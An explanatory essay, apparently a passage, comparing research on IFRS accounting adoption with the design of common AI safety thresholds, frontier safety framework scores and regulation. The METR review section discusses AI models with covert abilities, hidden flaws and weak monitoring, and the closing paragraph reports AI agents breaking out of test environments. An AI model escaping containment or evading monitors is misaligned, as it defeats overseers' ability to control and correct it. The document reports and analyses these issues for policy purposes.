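The study is less informative about the effect of IFRS itself. Serious adopters had become more transparent in other ways, and investors might have rewarded them for that under any standards. The sorting could also partly reflect reverse causation, since a company whose shares become easier to trade may then attract more scrutiny. The study concludes that market effects around IFRS adoption also reflect companies' incentives and broader reporting strategies.

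### Five countries that changed enforcement

An earlier paper by the same team, *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske et al., 2008), found that liquidity rose on average when IFRS became compulsory, but that the benefits appeared only in countries where companies had reasons to be transparent and legal enforcement was strong. Bonsall and colleagues put the increase in liquidity at 3% to 6% in the year of adoption. Many people concluded that IFRS works if a country enforces it properly.

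Christensen and colleagues tested that conclusion with 613,752 quarterly observations of companies between 2001 and 2009. The data covered up to 35 countries that adopted IFRS and 21 that did not. The researchers wanted to distinguish between four explanations for the gains:

1. IFRS was the main cause.
2. IFRS helped, but only in countries whose institutions were already strong.
3. Some countries changed their enforcement when they adopted IFRS, and the enforcement or the combination caused the gains.
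4. Something unrelated to company accounts was responsible, such as the EU's new securities laws.

One of their measures was the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share. If investors can buy at €100.50 and sell at €99.50, the spread is €1, or 1% of the price, which was typical of the companies in the study. Traders widen the spread when they worry that the other side knows more than they do, so better accounts should narrow it. Spreads also respond quickly, which helps separate the effects of events a few months apart.

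The researchers surveyed national regulators, accounting partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers and a few academics to find out which countries had changed enforcement. Five European countries had made substantial changes around the time of the switch, such as setting up new agencies or increasing penalties or budgets: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK. In all five, regulators began reviewing companies' accounts without waiting for a complaint.

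Liquidity rose by 18% to 23% in those five countries. The researchers found no reliable increase in the rest of the EU or among adopters elsewhere. For companies in the five countries, the gain was worth an average of $0.35 million to $1.5 million a year in lower trading costs.

To test the fourth explanation, the researchers relied on companies closing their books on different dates. A company whose financial year ended in December 2005 produced its first IFRS accounts two quarters before one whose year ended in June 2006, but a new insider-trading law applied to both from the same day. The gains in the EU remained after the researchers controlled for such laws, so unrelated changes probably did not cause them.

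The second explanation also fit the evidence poorly. Countries that had good regulators but had not changed their enforcement mostly showed no clear gains, and their gains were always smaller than those of the five. Outside the EU, even countries with good regulators had no measurable gains.

The most direct evidence against the first explanation comes from companies that had chosen to adopt IFRS early. Their accounting hardly changed when IFRS became compulsory, but the liquidity of their shares rose, and only in the countries that had changed enforcement. This also counts against large benefits from comparability. If those benefits were large, early adopters' shares should have become easier to trade in every IFRS country, because investors could now compare them with many more companies.

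Some countries changed their standards and their enforcement at different times, or changed only one of them.

| | Enforcement changed substantially | No substantial change in enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted IFRS | Gains in the five European countries, and around later enforcement changes in places such as Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey | No reliable average gain |
| Had not adopted IFRS | Gains in Japan | The comparison group |

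Three of the five countries with gains, the UK, the Netherlands and Norway, already had national standards quite similar to IFRS. On one list of 21 possible differences from IFRS, the UK had one and Luxembourg had 18. Because these three countries had relatively little accounting to change, it is harder to credit the new standards with the gains.

The researchers did not claim to have measured the effect of enforcement. They admitted that deciding which changes were "substantive" was somewhat subjective, and a country that tightened enforcement may have improved other things, such as audit regulation, at the same time. They also couldn't rule out that enforcement works only once good standards are in place.

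These results support Ball's argument that standards alone achieve little, but not all of his advice. He thought the most important reform was to let shareholders and lenders sue, and that politicians should stay out of financial reporting as much as possible. In the five countries, the gains followed changes made mainly in public supervision.

### The case that the standards mattered too

Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, looked at the same results and concluded that the changes in standards and in enforcement were both necessary. They pointed out that the benefits were largest where a country made both changes together.

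Some of the details suggest that the standards themselves mattered. In a simpler version of the analysis, combining IFRS with new enforcement narrowed bid-ask spreads by more than the sum of the two separate effects, though the extra gain on the broader measure of liquidity was not statistically significant. Christensen and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Byard and co-authors, in which analysts' forecasts improved only in countries that had both strong legal systems and national rules very different from IFRS. If the standards had been irrelevant, the size of the gap between national rules and IFRS should not have mattered.

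"Necessary" still seems too strong, because liquidity rose in Japan without IFRS. But Japan is only one country, and its enforcement changes differed from Europe's.

In 2024, Bonsall and colleagues argued that an average can hide gains among companies whose shares were hardest to trade, since those companies may have had the least informative accounts to begin with. They also objected that the 2013 study combined companies that switched at different times. This method is common but can bias estimates, partly because companies that have already switched may serve as the comparison group for those that switch later.

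They first repeated the original analysis with their own data and again found no overall gain from IFRS. They then focused on 2005 to 2007, used a broader measure of trading costs, and estimated the effect separately for companies with low and high trading costs. The gain was about three times as large for companies near the high end as for those near the low end. It also appeared in EU countries that had not substantially changed enforcement, including those with weaker regulators. Outside the EU, they found only limited evidence of gains, and in countries with weak regulators, the most easily traded shares became harder to trade.

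This is the best evidence so far that the standards themselves had an effect. The method removes the effect of anything that hit all companies in a country in the same quarter, but, as Bonsall and colleagues acknowledge, it can't remove a change that affected only the companies switching to IFRS. New enforcement may have been such a change. EU law required every member state to make sure that companies complied with IFRS, and Christensen and colleagues had heard that the new enforcement bodies did not target companies using other rules. A country could have started checking IFRS accounts a little more closely without anyone calling the change substantial.

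Bonsall and colleagues consider this unlikely in countries with weak regulators, which is reasonable but hard to confirm. The evidence for enforcement is stronger, because gains followed enforcement at different times and under different rulebooks. The standards may also have helped some companies, most plausibly those in the EU whose shares were hardest to trade.

### Adoption is not convergence

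Nearly all of this research is about adoption, in which a country replaces its rulebook with another. The FASB and the IASB instead changed their two rulebooks gradually over many years, so American companies had no switch date that would give researchers a clear before and after to compare. Separating the effects of standards from those of enforcement would also require data from countries that changed each independently of the other, and Christensen and colleagues write that such data does not exist.

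David Koo, John Jiang and Isabel Wang studied more directly whether the remaining differences matter, using earlier studies, company data, and comparisons of the two rulebooks by KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers. According to George Mason University, Koo argues that since people generally regard the two as similar in quality, investors might learn too little from a full American switch to justify the cost. He notes that the boards still cooperate on new standards, and that the SEC has a seat on the body that monitors the IASB's parent.

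His conclusion fits the adoption studies, which give little reason to expect large gains when a country with good standards and strict enforcement changes only its standards. But the spread of IFRS shows only that countries found it useful, which doesn't mean it made accounts better. A list of differences between rulebooks also doesn't show how much each one matters.

ICAEW, an institute of chartered accountants, concludes from research of this kind that governments that want better accounts may achieve more by working on managers' incentives and the institutions around companies than by changing the standards further. This seems right for quality but is less convincing for comparability, because two honest companies with strict auditors will still report different profits if one has to deduct development costs immediately and the other does not.

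The old reconciliation statements probably provide the cleanest evidence on convergence itself. The same managers prepared both sets of results under the same regulator, so the shrinking gap between them at European companies could not simply reflect better enforcement or managers becoming more honest. But for companies using IFRS, this evidence ends in 2007, before the boards had finished any of their three biggest joint projects.

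## Where common AI thresholds could lose rigor

Common accounting rules made companies easier to compare but did not reliably make their accounts better. Common AI thresholds could have a similar or worse result. A threshold's rigor depends on how early it triggers, how specific it is and how well outsiders can check it, and developers and governments could weaken all three while trying to agree. They might settle on the least demanding rule, agree on vague wording, leave a rule unchanged as models change, or adopt a rule in name without following it.

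### Twelve safety frameworks, scored

What a common rule would gain or lose depends on what developers promise now. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI developers manage risk. The study dates from December 2025, and its authors later revised it. They took 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them under four headings, which count equally:

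- **Identification:** does the company look for new kinds of risk and work out how they could lead to harm?
- **Analysis:** does it say how much risk it will accept, and turn that into thresholds?
- **Treatment:** does it specify safeguards in advance and test them?
- **Governance:** who decides, who can object and who audits?

A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% only if the researchers could hardly imagine a better one. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

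| Company | Overall | Analysis | Identification | Governance | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 26% | 49% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 32% | 35% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 17% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 22% | 12% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 7% | 25% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 11% | 21% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 5% |
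| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 18% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 39% | 47% | 75% | 54% |

The last row combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all the practices behind those scores would score 54%, three times the median.

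Copying would help least with thresholds, which are part of risk analysis. Companies can borrow risk committees and internal audits from banking or aviation, but there may not yet be a mature method for setting AI thresholds. None of the twelve companies states what probability of severe harm it would accept, and eight score 10% or less for numerical thresholds. None says how well its safeguards must work, for example by requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed.

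The scores measure what a framework promises and reflect little of how early a threshold is triggered. A company could score well with a threshold so high that a dangerous model would be on sale before reaching it. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The study covers Anthropic's policy from before its February 2026 rewrite. Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also assesses what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

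### A floor at the weakest, median or best practice

An agreement that needs everyone's consent tends to end up close to what the least willing party will accept. Stricter companies can then relax to that level and still say they comply.

| Where the common rule is set | Overall score | Score for analysis | Effect on the twelve companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest practice | 6% at most | 5% at most | None has to promise anything new |
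| Median | 18% | 17% | Five have to promise more, and five could promise less |
| Best practice | 54% | 39% | All have to promise more |

The 6% is the average of the lowest scores under the four headings: 7%, 5%, 5% and 7%. A rule containing only what all twelve companies already promise would probably score lower, because the company with the lowest score under a heading is not the weakest on every criterion.

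A rule set at the median would require about as much as Amazon's or Microsoft's framework does. Anthropic could still meet it if its score fell by almost half.

A best-practice rule would include Anthropic's fixed testing schedule, Amazon's detailed security measures and G42's yearly external audits. Companies would find it harder to call a promise impractical when a competitor had already made it. But companies outside the leading five have the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and some of them may have made promises they never expect to have to act on.

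*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Researchers can also propose weak minimum standards without being lobbied. For example, a company that doubles its pace and stays there never triggers the five-times rule for AI research.

The best way to keep common thresholds rigorous is probably to base the minimum on the strongest practices that companies have shown to work, and give other companies time to catch up. A company that already has a stricter rule should have to explain publicly why it wants to relax it. Banning companies from relaxing their rules would discourage them from making ambitious commitments.

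### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several frameworks already let a developer take less careful competitors into account.

| Framework | What the clause allows | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them | OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor |
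| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | Weaker safeguards if a competitor's model already creates the risk | The extra risk from Anthropic's model must be small |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weighing its model's extra risk relative to competitors when deciding on release | No fixed method |
| Meta | No crossing unless the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | The comparison is part of the threshold itself |

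Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 90%. Attackers whom OpenAI blocks can go to the competitor, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards now protect fewer people but still drive customers away. OpenAI's clause promises that it will stay more protective than the competitor, so it might relax to 92%. A developer that hasn't made that promise might go down to 90%. If a newcomer then releases a model whose safeguards stop only 80%, the process can start again.

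Each step may look reasonable, but together they would let eight times as many attempts get past OpenAI's safeguards as before. The least careful developer, which may not have signed any agreement, would in effect set the standard for everyone. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies measuring themselves against each other can lower their standards together.

A common floor would limit this if developers could relax to the floor but not below it. It would not help much against a developer that no participating government can reach, since attackers could still use that developer's model.

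### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made the best-known retreat from a unilateral promise in February 2026. The summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company was to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped this as an unconditional commitment.

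Anthropic gave three main reasons:

1. The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick biological tests, which no longer showed that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. This gave the company a weak case for asking others to act.
2. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation.
3. One company might not be able to meet the highest requirements alone. A RAND report had described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

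Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguards so they would be easy to meet, but rejected this because it went against the policy's purpose. Competition also mattered. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded such promises were worthless. An Anthropic insider replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both points are fair. The policy did include that warning, but a promise that lapses when competition gets difficult stops protecting people when they most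 need it.

The current policy replaces the old commitment with three narrower ones. Its promises to delay apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
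| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these includes a promise to delay when the race is close and one competitor is careless, which may be the most likely situation. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors and each has an 80% chance of having strong, well-documented safeguards. If those chances are independent, all four would have them only 41% of the time. If regulators enforced a common floor, all four would be much more likely to have such safeguards, and a firm commitment to delay would be much more likely to apply.

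Even after dropping the commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it had also delayed training. The policy allows for this, since it says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. But as with Mythos Preview, outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, and they cannot use the policy to determine when the pause should end.

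### The case for letting rulebooks compete

Some economists would question whether a common rule is desirable. Dye and Sunder (2001), in *Why Not Allow FASB and IASB Standards to Compete in the U.S.?*, considered letting each American company choose between the two boards' standards. Companies could pick the rules that suited their business, and investors could learn something from the choice. Each board would also have a reason to improve its rules, because it could lose users, and an interest group would gain less by capturing it.

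Companies that can choose their accounting rules might choose the laxest. Investors can discourage this by demanding a higher return from companies with lax accounts. If they demand 8% a year from companies with strict accounts and 9% from those with lax ones, a company with €1 billion of capital would pay an extra €10 million a year for using the lax rules. It would choose them only if hiding its problems were worth more than that.

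AI developers face a weaker penalty because most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are neither customers nor investors. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $200 million in delayed sales and reduces the expected harm to strangers by $1 billion. Society would want the safeguard, but the developer would lose money by adopting it. Customers might even prefer the less restricted model.

Competition can still push standards up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. Almost every time a few recruits did so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. According to the *International AI Safety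 Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve.

This is good evidence that companies copy each other's documents, but weaker evidence that they copy expensive safeguards. Amodei also has a stake in the theory, since it justifies his company's existence, and he concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom.

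The two positions are easier to reconcile for AI than for accounting, because a threshold can be a minimum. Developers could compete to exceed a common minimum, and regulators could raise it when one company showed that a stricter practice worked. This would also keep some of the value of experiments, since a mistake in a single detailed rulebook would cause failures everywhere at once.

### Agreeing on vague words

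Negotiators who cannot agree on a number can often agree on a qualitative term that each side interprets differently, so the common text hides their disagreement. Google DeepMind's last major revision, which Stelling and colleagues compared with the previous version, shows how specific wording can disappear even within one company.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Substantial acceleration "from historical rates" |
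| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One threshold based on expected harm |
| Safety arguments | The company will update them after new attack tests | The company may update them "if deemed necessary" |
| Oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

The newer version uses much the same formula for biological weapons and cyberattacks, so its thresholds are more uniform but less specific. A common rulebook that had to cover several companies as well as several risks could lose specificity in the same way.

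xAI changed its verbs. Its February 2025 draft said what the company "would" do, while the August version mostly says what it "may" do. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed. Grok 4, released in July between the two versions, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. This doesn't prove that xAI removed them for that reason, and companies may simplify a public document without changing what they do. But neither company published a detailed explanation, so outsiders could not tell a correction from a retreat.

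When negotiators can't agree on a number to define a shared term such as "substantial", each developer could publish the number it uses. If one company takes "substantial" to mean 1.5 times the usual rate of progress and another takes it to mean five times, readers can at least see the difference. Regulators would also need to specify what a company must do when it crosses a threshold, because a precise threshold achieves little if the company only "may consider" a response.

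### Freezing a rule while models change

A common rule is harder to change than a company's own, because everyone who agreed to it has to agree again. Thresholds may need frequent changes. Anthropic added one for automated AI research to its policy in October 2024, split it in March 2025, rewrote it in February 2026, and revised it again in April and July. The FASB and the IASB took four years to get from their first joint draft on revenue to a final standard, which is longer than Anthropic's policy has existed.

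Evidence also goes out of date. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of biological risk and reports that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A common rule that required this kind of evidence would always rely partly on tests of older models.

California made SB 53 harder to update. An earlier version would have let the attorney general write further rules. The final version instead has the Department of Technology send recommendations to the legislature, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. An outdated definition therefore stays in force until lawmakers pass another bill. This protects companies from sudden changes by an official, but models may change several times before the legislature acts.

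The best remedy is to put the parts that age quickly in a separate annex. The main text could say what the threshold is for and what developers must do when they cross it. The annex could name the tests, budgets and scores, and an expert body could review it every six months. Whenever that body changed a test, it could publish an impact assessment, like the one CESR proposed, naming any recent models that would move above or below the threshold. This would make it much harder to weaken the threshold without anyone noticing.

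### Adopting the label without the practice

Companies that adopted international accounting standards in name only got little benefit from them, and AI developers can adopt frameworks the same way. At the time of Stelling and colleagues' study, six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments still had no published framework, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. xAI had published a framework that promised to share test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

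A common threshold would make compliance labels more persuasive. If every developer could say that it met the same standard, customers and governments might stop asking how each one tested its models. The company that tested least thoroughly would gain most, because it would get the same label while spending the least on testing.

The remedy is to have outsiders check the practice, with enough access to disagree. None of the twelve frameworks the study scored promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's newer *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) is stronger on this point than the version the study scored. It has external reviewers comment publicly on some of the company's risk reports within 30 days, and restricts what they publish only to protect confidential information. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but since April 2026 the Long-Term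 Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has had to approve them. A separate yearly review covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

### METR's October 2026 review

METR examined one part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended was low. Its reasons were that the models probably lacked strong covert abilities, that training was unlikely to have given them severe hidden flaws, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what went wrong.

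In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

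An outsider who checked only the conclusion would have found that METR and Anthropic agreed. They disagreed about the reasons, and that disagreement matters more for the next model because an argument that relies on limited capabilities gets weaker with every release. METR could see the disagreement only because it had evidence that the public did not. Without that kind of access, a common threshold would let outsiders compare conclusions but not the arguments behind them.

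### What regulators can enforce

California's SB 53 holds each developer to its own framework rather than to a common minimum standard, so a vague threshold is safer for a developer to publish. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that completes a simulated cyberattack in at least 20% of runs, while another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both release models that succeed in 40% of runs, only the first has clearly broken its framework.

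It is difficult to check whether a company keeps even its own promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on whistleblowers, press reports and suspicion. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company large enough to have the fullest duties. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 1047 would have linked penalties to computing costs. California can still improve the system without a new law, because it has not yet settled how detailed frameworks must be. Singer and colleagues expect this choice, among others, to shape the system for years.

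The EU has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

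The Commission's powers address the label problem better than California's do, because its officials can test a model without waiting for a complaint. But the Commission has no shared capability threshold to apply to every model. It can only object that a developer's self-chosen tier is not measurable, or that the developer ignored that tier.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after AI agents from both companies broke out of test environments. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, in an account carried by Reuters, that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, so the first big case may be about whether the Commission can act before a model is on the market.
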